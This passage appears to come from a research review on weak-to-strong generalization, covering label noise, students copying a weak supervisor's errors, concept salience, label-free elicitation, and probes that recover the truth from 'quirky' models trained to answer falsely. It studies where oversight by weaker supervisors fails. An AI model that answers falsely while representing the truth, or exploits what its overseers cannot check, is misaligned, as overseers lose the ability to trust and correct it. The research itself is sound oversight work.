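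These limits apply to learners with no other source of information, but a pretrained model also has what it learned in pretraining. If it already represents correctness as a single property shared by easy and hard programs, it may extend what it learns on the easy programs to the hard ones, despite the labels on the hard ones. The upper bound also assumes that the learner can represent the classifier that best fits the noisy labels, so the learner must be able to reproduce the supervisor's pattern of errors.

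### When the supervisor is a model

A weak model is not literally noisy, because if it labels by choosing its most probable answer, it gives the same program the same label every time. Its errors only look random to a student that can't predict them. The same 82% supervisor could therefore produce very different students, depending on which distinctions each student draws:

- A student that can predict every individual error will copy them all and score 82%.
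- A student that separates easy from hard programs, but can't predict individual errors within either group, will score 80%.
- A student that separates only correct from incorrect programs will score 100%, provided the supervisor's errors are equally common in both. It sees 82% right labels for each and never notices that the wrong ones cluster on hard programs.

The third student does best because it draws the fewest distinctions. Extra capability could therefore hurt a student if it mainly helps the student recognise where its supervisor goes wrong, but it could also help by making correctness easier to identify.

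Human labeling errors sometimes behave much like random noise. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, a collection of 50,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to these labels using features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and made no allowance for the errors. The classifier was 95.7% accurate, and the same method reached 98.8% with less noisy versions of the labels. If 98.8% is taken as the ceiling, the classifier trained on the noisiest labels closed about 92% of the gap between the labels' own 60% accuracy and that ceiling.

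In the AlexNet experiment, where a similar share of the labels was wrong, the students recovered only about half the gap. The comparison is loose, because those students had a hundred times as many categories and only about 40 images for each, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10N. But a difference in the errors could well be part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong category is the most likely label for no more than 4% of the CIFAR-10N images. They call this a conjecture. It also comes from a task that people find easy, so it is little evidence of how people err on work they can barely judge.

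### When averaging takes too long to compute

Sometimes the labels contain enough information to identify the truth, but no one knows a fast way to do so. The standard example is a parity function. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to find those positions.

With clean labels this is easy, because every example is an equation about the secret positions. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to solve for them by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for simultaneous equations. Elimination adds equations together to cancel unknowns, so when some labels are wrong, the sum of t equations is right more often than chance only by an amount proportional to (1 − 2r)^t. At r = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.8 for one equation to about 0.00001 for a sum of 50, and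 detecting an advantage that small would take billions of such sums.

The best known algorithm for large amounts of data, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003, keeps the sums short. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain how it works:

1. Divide the n positions into about (log n)/2 blocks.
2. Sort the equations into buckets so that those in each bucket agree on the last block. Adding two equations from the same bucket cancels that block.
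3. Repeat for each remaining block but one. What is left includes equations with a single unknown, each the sum of at most about √n originals.
4. Find many such equations for the same unknown and take a majority vote.

For n = 100, each sum contains at most about 10 equations, so at r = 0.1 the advantage is still about 0.1. But the algorithm needs a huge supply of equations to find enough that agree. Its running time and the number of equations it needs both grow as 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than trying all 2^n possibilities. In 2005, Lyubashevsky found a version that needs little more than n equations but takes even longer, 2^O(n/log log n). Kothari and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that these two results were still the best known after more than twenty years. Cryptographers rely on the problem being hard, though nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible.

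Even a little noise can make learning hard. At error rates around (log n)/n, a learner can draw batches of n equations until it finds one with no errors, which takes only polynomial time. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time method is known at slightly higher rates, such as (log² n)/n. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), when data are scarce the best algorithms take time 2^O(rn), where r is the error rate, so at a fixed error rate the time is exponential in n.

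Parity shows why elicitation can succeed where teaching would fail. With 100 bits and a 10% error rate, a few hundred labels contain enough information to identify the secret positions, but searching through 2^100 candidates is hard. If pretraining had already narrowed the list to a thousand, a computer could check each one against the labels almost instantly. Parity is not a realistic model of fine-tuning, though, because neural networks trained by gradient descent struggle to learn large parities even when every label is clean.

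### What neural networks do with wrong labels

The theory describes learners that find the best fit to unlimited data. Neural networks have limited data and are flexible enough to fit it in ways that don't carry over to new examples. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned to reproduce every training label. Because the labels had no relation to the images, the networks must have memorised them.

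In the same year, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, they added 100 with random labels, and networks still reached over 90% accuracy on new images. This fits the limit for ten categories. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so about 10.9% of the labels on images of a given digit are right, while each wrong digit accounts for about 9.9%. With enough images, a network can detect this difference of about one percentage point.

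Whether a network averages out wrong labels or memorises them depends partly on when training stops. The network learns real patterns first, because examples that share a pattern push its weights in the same direction, while random errors push in conflicting directions and largely cancel. Once it fits the correctly labelled examples, most of the remaining penalty comes from the wrong labels, so further training makes the network memorise them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) recounts that Liu and colleagues identified this early-learning effect in 2020 and used it to argue for stopping early. Tänzer and colleagues later saw similar stages when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to find names in text with noisy labels.

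*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same sequence in a simplified weak-to-strong setting. The weak model can learn only the easy features of an image, so it does no better than chance on images that have only hard features. The paper proves that, with abundant data, a strong student passes through a stage in which it makes almost no errors on new images, even though its predictions still differ from many of its training labels. This is possible because a large share of the images have both kinds of feature, so the student can learn the hard features from images that the weak model labels correctly. In the paper's simulations, continuing to train until the student matched every label removed nearly all of the gain.

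*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested three language models on a task close to the textbook case. The researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random, then trained the models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. If we treat the labels as a supervisor that is 80%, 70% or 60% accurate, we can calculate a PGR for each result, shown in brackets.

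| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% (0.95) | 88.8% (0.88) | 75.5% (0.50) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% (0.74) | 81.6% (0.48) | 57.7% (−0.07) |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% (0.82) | 95.1% (1.04) | 85.1% (0.74) |

With unlimited data, a learner that found the best classifier would have a PGR of 1 in every column. The models came fairly close with 20% of the labels flipped but fell well short with 40%, where averaging out the errors takes nine times as much data. Qwen2 did worst. It had scored 70% before any fine-tuning, and training on the noisiest labels lowered its accuracy below that. A student that gave each new review the label of the most similar training review would score about 60%, which suggests that Qwen2 was mostly reproducing individual labels and doing very little averaging. The Llama-2 results are erratic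 (it did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none), so small differences in the table probably mean little.

In the translation task, the researchers replaced up to 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences. Scores for the two stronger models fell by only 3 to 5%. Unrelated sentences have almost nothing in common, so no single wrong answer competes with the right one. In question answering, however, Qwen2's score dropped from 68 to 50, even though the replacements were randomly chosen answers and the same reasoning should apply. Scattering errors over many possible answers evidently isn't always enough for a learner to average them out.

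How a developer updates the model may also matter. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that methods which train only a small number of added parameters are usually more robust to noisy labels than updating the whole network, presumably because they leave less room for memorising. Qwen2 is a partial counterexample, since it was trained with such a method and still did worse than GPT-2, which was not. Early learning also seems to occur when a model is not trained to imitate labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in reinforcement learning with half the answers wrong.

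Stopping training early helps only if the truth is easier to learn than the errors. This is true of random flips, because they have no pattern to learn. A supervisor's errors on hard cases may well have a pattern, and a network can learn it as early as it learns the truth. Dawei Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT handled synthetic random noise well, but its accuracy dropped substantially when the errors were realistic and depended on the example.

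## Why do equally accurate supervisors give different results?

Equally accurate supervisors can give different results because some errors are easier for a student to predict and therefore copy. Burns and colleagues tested this in three experiments that kept the number of wrong labels the same and varied how easily the student could copy those errors.

### Errors the student can reproduce

The first experiment used linear probes so that the student would be able to copy its supervisor perfectly. The researchers ran the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its activations, a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. The student was a probe on all the features. The supervisors were probes on only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000, and their accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%. A student could copy any of these supervisors exactly by ignoring the extra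 features.

The researchers then trained students on 13,000 examples with three kinds of labels.

| Source of the labels | Errors the student could predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on some of the student's features | All of them | The student barely improved on its supervisor |
| Ground truth with random flips, at the same accuracy | None | The student was far more accurate than its labels |
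| The 300-feature probe, with random flips added | Only the probe's own errors | The student came close to the accuracy of the probe without the flips |

The mixed case is probably the most realistic. The 300-feature probe was 80.3% accurate, and flipping a tenth of its labels at random lowers their accuracy to about 74.2%. A student that reaches 80% after training on the flipped labels seems to have beaten them by six points, but it may still make most of the probe's original mistakes. Human labels could cause the same problem if they contain both careless slips and shared misconceptions. A student might learn the misconceptions without reproducing the slips, and its improvement over the labels would look like successful elicitation.

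### Six ways to place the same number of errors

The second experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on three language datasets. Burns and colleagues counted how many labels a weak model got wrong, then made other sets of labels with the same number of errors by flipping ground-truth labels. This gave six sets in all:

- the weak model's own labels
- flips on randomly chosen examples
- flips on the longest prompts
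- flips on the shortest prompts
- flips on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- flips on the examples where the ceiling model was most confident and correct

In one of the last two sets, the labels are wrong where the student has the least knowledge to counter them, while in the other they contradict the student where it should be most confident.

All six sets of labels were equally accurate, but the researchers report that PGR varied "wildly" between them. Randomly flipped labels were an easy case, so the researchers warn against relying on them in experiments meant to study human supervision.

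Not every study finds that the type of error matters. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three types of noise in preference data and found that, at the same rate, they did about equal harm. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. One possible explanation for the similar harm is that the three types differed in how researchers generated them but didn't give the model different rules to learn.

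The error rate may also determine how much the pattern of errors matters. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compared two ways of generating errors that depend on the example. Both had similar effects at low and medium error rates. At high rates, the newer one caused failures that the older one did not, including in a training method designed for noisy labels. The failures remained when the researchers first removed the ambiguous examples, so they attribute the failures to the structure of the errors.

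### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues added "I think this is {weak label}. What do you think?" to every prompt, replacing the placeholder with "correct" or "incorrect" depending on the weak model's answer. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating that word.

Average PGR across the tasks fell from about 0.2 without the added sentence to 0.002 with it. This is the best controlled of the three experiments because the labels, and therefore the supervisor's errors, stayed the same, as did the student's pretraining. Making imitation trivially easy was enough to remove almost all of the gain.

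It is an extreme case, since a student normally has to work out what label its supervisor would give. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens to a lesser extent in ordinary cases. They expect that, of two strong models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse under plain fine-tuning.

### Learning the task first and the errors later

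A student can start copying its supervisor's errors before it finishes one epoch, a full pass through the training data. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiment, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on new examples often rose at first and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising. The much larger students were learning something general about how the supervisor goes wrong. Overfitting usually means memorising particular examples after seeing them several times, which can't explain the fall because the students saw each comparison only once.

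More data would not solve this problem, because with unlimited data the model should imitate its supervisor perfectly, including its errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result for a regression model, where plain training on biased weak labels does not converge to the true function.

The late copying lowers PGR more on language tasks than in reward modelling. When Burns and colleagues used ground truth to choose when to stop training, PGR rose by about 15 points on language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

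Developers who have only weak labels can't find the best moment to stop training. They can hold some weak labels back and stop when the student no longer gets better at predicting them, but on language tasks this did about 10 points worse than stopping by ground truth. Held-out weak labels can show that a student has memorised chance patterns in its training set, but not that it has learned the supervisor's consistent errors. The held-out labels contain the same errors, so a student that learns them gets a better score.

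How soon students start copying their supervisor's errors depends on the kind of errors. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often learned the task for a while before they learned the mistakes. When the labels were flipped on the longest prompts instead, students learned the errors much faster, so there was less time for stopping training early to help. When the labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

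Students also overfit to weak labels when they write out solutions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this for three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks.

Long training may also make a student forget what it already knew. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a small neural network that learned a hard skill in pretraining and is now learning an easier one from its teacher. Too much training on the teacher's outputs can make it forget the hard skill. This could partly explain why some chess students ended up worse than they were before fine-tuning, though nobody has tested this.

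### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, especially on examples the supervisor had got wrong. One might expect the opposite, because larger students have more capacity to fit whatever the labels contain.

On a task with two possible answers, copying fewer errors directly raises accuracy. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, g the share of its right answers that the student repeats, and h the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. Then

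student accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Take a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and a student that repeats 95% of its right answers. If the student also repeats 80% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 72.5%. If it repeats only 60% of them, its accuracy is 78.5%.

The formula fails for chess, where a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose another bad move. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, but those with the smallest supervisors were hardly more accurate.

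Even when a question has only two possible answers, imitating the supervisor less closely helps only if the student rejects more of the supervisor's wrong answers than of its right ones. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, the students became worse at predicting the supervisor, particularly early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

It is not settled why larger students copy less. Researchers report a similar effect in knowledge distillation, where a model trained on another's predictions often fits them surprisingly badly despite having enough capacity. A small model's mistakes may be an odd thing for a large model to learn, because in pretraining the large model learned a lot about the subject of the questions but was not specifically trained to predict how small models go wrong.

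### Are human errors easier to copy?

That explanation would not apply to human supervisors, because pretraining does train models to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Larger students might therefore copy more errors from human labels, reversing the trend.

A student can learn human errors only if they follow a pattern, and on reasoning questions they do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people the same questions twice. People were 3.84 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. Random slips would not produce this pattern. It may partly reflect that some questions are hard for everyone, but a student could learn that too.

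Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that models had answered wrongly. With three wrong options, a model picking among them at random would match the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. A model with half a billion parameters matched it 51.6% of the time, and one with 72 billion matched it 59.3%. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models and people make similar kinds of errors in similar proportions, although the order of the material affected people more strongly and more consistently.

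Training can make models more accurate at predicting what a student with a given misconception would answer. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, did this by generating examples of wrong answers together with the misconceptions behind them, then training models on those examples.

These studies show that models can predict some human errors, but not that fine-tuning on human labels would make them do so. A model that can predict a common misconception may also know the right answer, and fine-tuning could bring out either. The result probably also varies by task, since people's mistakes in labeling CIFAR-10N's small photographs behaved much more like random noise. In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having third-grade children supervise a strong model and checking whether the results resembled those with small models as supervisors. None of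 the studies here ran that test.

### When student and supervisor share mistakes

A student has little to set against a wrong label if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether such overlap predicts how much a student gains. They measured how similar the two models' answers were before training, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

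similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the other 75%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 60% of two-way questions and both wrong on 5%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, the similarity is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. (The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is.)

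Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using a loss that rewarded confidence. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Most of that relationship overlaps with the effect of the accuracy gap, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor tends to be unlike it and also has more to gain from any training. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still evidence that overlapping errors matter, but only as a modest predictor. The study also can't establish cause, because the researchers had no way to make two models less similar without changing their abilities.

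Their most useful result may be a breakdown of the test questions. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling was right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they followed the supervisor on the other 28.1% even though the same model could learn the right answer from better labels. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the student gained from its supervisor, which would mean that copying a supervisor can also help, though some of it may reflect chance differences between training runs.

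The overlap is greatest when a model supervises itself. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits and then trained on its own answers to longer sums. With the same amount of data and training, these answers did more harm than labels of similar accuracy whose errors were random numbers.

*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses a related measure, which is the rate of wrong labels on questions the model gets wrong minus the rate on questions it already gets right. A high value means that the labels are wrong much more often where the model needs help. The paper applies the measure to several methods in which a model that reads images and text trains on answers it has voted for or approved itself. The methods had similar label accuracy, with 33% to 38% of labels wrong, but the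 measure ranged from 22 to 79 percentage points.

In the paper's own method, the model first chooses a question and its answer, then creates an image to match. The difference was −6.5 points, and training corrected 14.4% of the model's initial errors, against 9.3% for the best of the other methods. But only 12% of this method's labels were wrong, so we can't attribute the better result to the placement of the errors alone.

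### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If students copy some errors and not others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that are linear models and for errors measured as average squared distance from the truth. In the simplest case, they divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it can't represent and filters out:

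supervisor error = inherited part + filtered part

student error = floor + inherited part

The floor is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's error is 5 in both cases, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A floor of 2 and the following split would produce those numbers:

| | Inherited | Filtered | Supervisor error | Student error |
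|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose two supervisors are grading essays. Most of the first supervisor's errors come from tiredness, which the student can't detect, while most of the second's come from being swayed by essay length, which the student can easily measure. The same reasoning explains the SciQ probes, where the student could represent everything its supervisor did and so filtered out none of the supervisor's errors.

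The criterion also applies to combining several supervisors. The usual approach gives more weight to supervisors with smaller errors. Li and Cai prove that this approach can leave an error above the floor that is arbitrarily many times larger than the best weighting would leave. This happens when one supervisor makes large errors that the student would filter out almost entirely. Weighting by accuracy gives that supervisor almost no weight, although the student should rely on it.

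No amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor to prefer, because comparing the supervisors' answers reveals where they disagree but not which of them is right or what errors they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs and each supervisor's answers are the same, and only the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's answers does worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other.

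A small set of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. Choosing among m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, no matter how many features the student has, so five supervisors require at most four estimates. The expected loss from a wrong choice shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels.

In a simulation, Li and Cai ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. Accuracy was a reasonable guide to value when the errors were spread evenly in all directions, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 means the two rankings are identical), but a poor guide when the errors had more structure, with a rank correlation of 0.34.

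In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the student learns during training how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it usually ends up giving the most to the most accurate one. This makes sense if the supervisors' errors are all about equally hard to copy. But if the most accurate supervisor's errors are also the easiest to copy, a less accurate supervisor could be a better teacher. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and leave open how often this happens with real models.

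## What makes a concept salient to a pretrained model?

Researchers have no agreed definition of salience. Loosely, a concept is salient to a model if the model picks it up readily from little or poor evidence. Burns and colleagues list "a good definition of 'salience'" among the questions their work leaves open. The hypothesis is that weak labels are enough when the wanted concept is already salient, because they only have to indicate which concept is wanted.

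*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the fraction of training examples on which it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can use it. Availability is much harder to define, because researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. If a supervisor is 80% accurate, the truth has a predictivity of 0.8, while "what the supervisor would say" has a predictivity of 1. A student will therefore learn the truth rather than the supervisor's answers only if the truth is more available.

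### Four measures

| Measure | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting accuracy | Asks the model directly, with no examples or a few | The model may know the answer but misunderstand the task |
| Linear-probe accuracy | Trains a linear classifier on the activations, using true labels | The information may be in another layer or in a non-linear form |
| Examples needed | Counts how many labels the model needs to learn the concept | It is very close to the outcome that salience is meant to explain |
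| Relative extractability | Compares how hard the concept and a rival feature are to extract | The researcher has to know the rival in advance |

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven language tasks. Most of their models did poorly, but the largest did well enough that prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Accuracy was lower when the five labels came from a weak supervisor, so how much of the model's knowledge a prompt brings out still depends on the labels. The researchers also suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks that resemble the pretraining text, in which case these results would overstate how well it works on other tasks.

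Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) introduced relative extractability in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was agreement between the verb and its subject, which always predicted the label. A rival feature, a singular noun just before the verb, appeared in every grammatical sentence and, at first, in no ungrammatical ones, so a model could learn either feature. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences that had only the rival feature, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed before it classified almost every sentence correctly.

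They measured how hard each feature was to extract by its minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to send someone the feature's value for every sentence, if that person already has the model's representations. To estimate it, they trained a classifier on a small block of examples, counted the bits needed to correct its predictions on the next block, and repeated this with more and more data. A classifier that becomes accurate quickly gives a low total. Then

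relative extractability = MDL(rival) / MDL(target)

A relative extractability above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the competing feature. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples to learn the target when relative extractability was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 (another pretrained language model) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, T5 learned it without any counterexamples.

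In a simpler test, a small network trained from scratch had to classify sequences of numbers, and the rival feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the target feature was whether the number 1 appeared, the network learned it with counterexamples making up just 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's MDL was about a thousand times the rival's, and the network failed to learn it even with a large share of counterexamples.

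The target in these experiments fitted every label, unlike the truth when labels are weak. Some evidence suggests that models can favor a feature that is easier to extract over one that fits the labels better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen that image models sometimes relied on a less predictive feature with a linear relationship to the labels rather than a more predictive one with a non-linear relationship. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies Lovering and colleagues' measure to training with rewards and reports a similar bias.

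A learner's preference can also change as it gets more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains this by treating learning as compression, in which a learner favors the rule that takes the fewest total bits to describe, including corrections for the labels the rule gets wrong. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A student that has learned the truth needs about 0.72 bits per label for corrections. A student that imitates the supervisor needs no corrections, but its rule takes longer to describe. If that rule takes 1,000 more bits, the truth requires fewer total bits up to about 1,400 labels, and imitation requires fewer after that. This would fit the reward-model students that learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. It would also mean that a concept's salience to a model depends on how much data the model will get.

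### What weak labels do to the activations

Burns and colleagues used linear probes to see how fine-tuning on weak labels changes what a student represents. These accuracies are averages over a subset of their language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, with true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

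The gap between 72% and 82% means that the base model's final activations don't hold the right answers in a completely linear form. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of that gap.

The probe did better after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels. It should have done worse if those labels had replaced the student's representation of the truth with the supervisor's judgments. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students fine-tuned on weak labels. The student seems to copy some of the supervisor's errors in its answers, while its activations separate right from wrong more cleanly than before. Burns and colleagues point to a related result by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that a model trained on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well.

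The probes read only the final activations, which a base model uses to predict the next word, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels taught the student anything about the truth. An earlier layer may already have held the right answers, and fine-tuning on the task may have carried them through to the final layer. That would still sharpen the concept where the student produces its answer. A developer can't use the 78% probe as a remedy, because training it requires true labels.

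### Making a concept more salient

If salience matters, raising it should improve the results. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, the task with the lowest PGR. They first trained the base model to predict the text of every response in ChatGPT's preference data, good and bad, without showing it which responses people preferred. Then they fine-tuned it on weak labels as usual. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without being told which reviews were positive.

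The extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Because it also improved models trained on true preferences, the researchers applied it to the ceiling model too and measured the gain against that higher ceiling. When they also used ground truth to stop training at the best point, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, close to the results on the other tasks.

This is the closest to a direct test of the hypothesis, since the weak labels stayed the same and only the student's preparation changed. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so they may have contained knowledge that the student lacked. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using only responses from weaker models. They also didn't report how salient helpfulness was before and after the extra training, so the text may have made helpfulness easier to pick out, or it may just have made the model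 better at reading conversations.

### Eliciting a concept without any labels

If a concept is salient enough, a model might not need labels for it at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, and scores each set by

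score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one concept. The second part is needed because giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict.

Logical consistency only requires that a claim and its reverse get opposite labels. Given the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "cheating on tests is more harmless than writing correct code", it is consistent to label the first false and the second true, but the model would have difficulty predicting one label from the other. The labels are easier to predict from each other if both claims are labeled false.

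There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and show the model the other labelled examples. Give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
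4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search get out of a poor early solution.
5. Repeat until every example has a label, then fine-tune the model on the result.

Wen and colleagues used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The zero-shot column shows approximately how well the base models did when simply asked.

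| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label each) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Not listed | 79.7% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

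People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that human labels could not have demonstrated. Its elaborate search may be unnecessary, though. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute, by repeatedly putting the model's own earlier answers in the prompt as examples and asking again.

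These results also show that measures of salience can disagree badly. The zero-shot accuracies are close to guessing, which would suggest that the concepts were not salient. Yet the same models learned the concepts from their own labels almost as well as from ground truth.

To test whether ICM's labels work simply because Llama models tolerate label errors well, Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were just as accurate but had random errors, and put each set in the prompt as examples. ICM's labels worked substantially better. In weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, random errors are usually the easier case, and in the addition experiment a model's own mistakes did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels follow the model's own understanding of the task, so even the wrong ones make clear which concept it should apply.

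Larger tests had mixed results. Wen and colleagues trained a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average, the assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. When both reward models were trained on 5,000 comparisons, the one using ICM's labels was less accurate on average.

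The researchers also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem the better one. The model was asked only which poem was better, with no indication that the sun mattered. ICM did no better than guessing.

The failure shows that "salient" can mean either easy for the model to detect or in line with its prior expectations. Whether a poem contains the word "sun" is presumably one of the easiest things for a language model to detect, so the feature should be highly extractable, but nothing about the question makes it the natural answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, showing that methods such as ICM succeed when the model's prior expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. Without labels, a concept has to be both easy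 to detect and expected. Weak labels might make an unexpected concept easy to elicit if it is easy to detect, because even faulty labels would indicate that the word "sun" mattered.

### When the truth survives in the activations

A model can still represent the truth after developers have trained it to answer falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, his answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

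The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, using the right answers as labels, and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answers match the model's output, so a probe could learn to predict either one. The best method mostly predicted the truth, recovering 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the figure was 75%.

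Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A probe on the final activations, like the one Burns and colleagues used, could therefore miss knowledge that the model still has.

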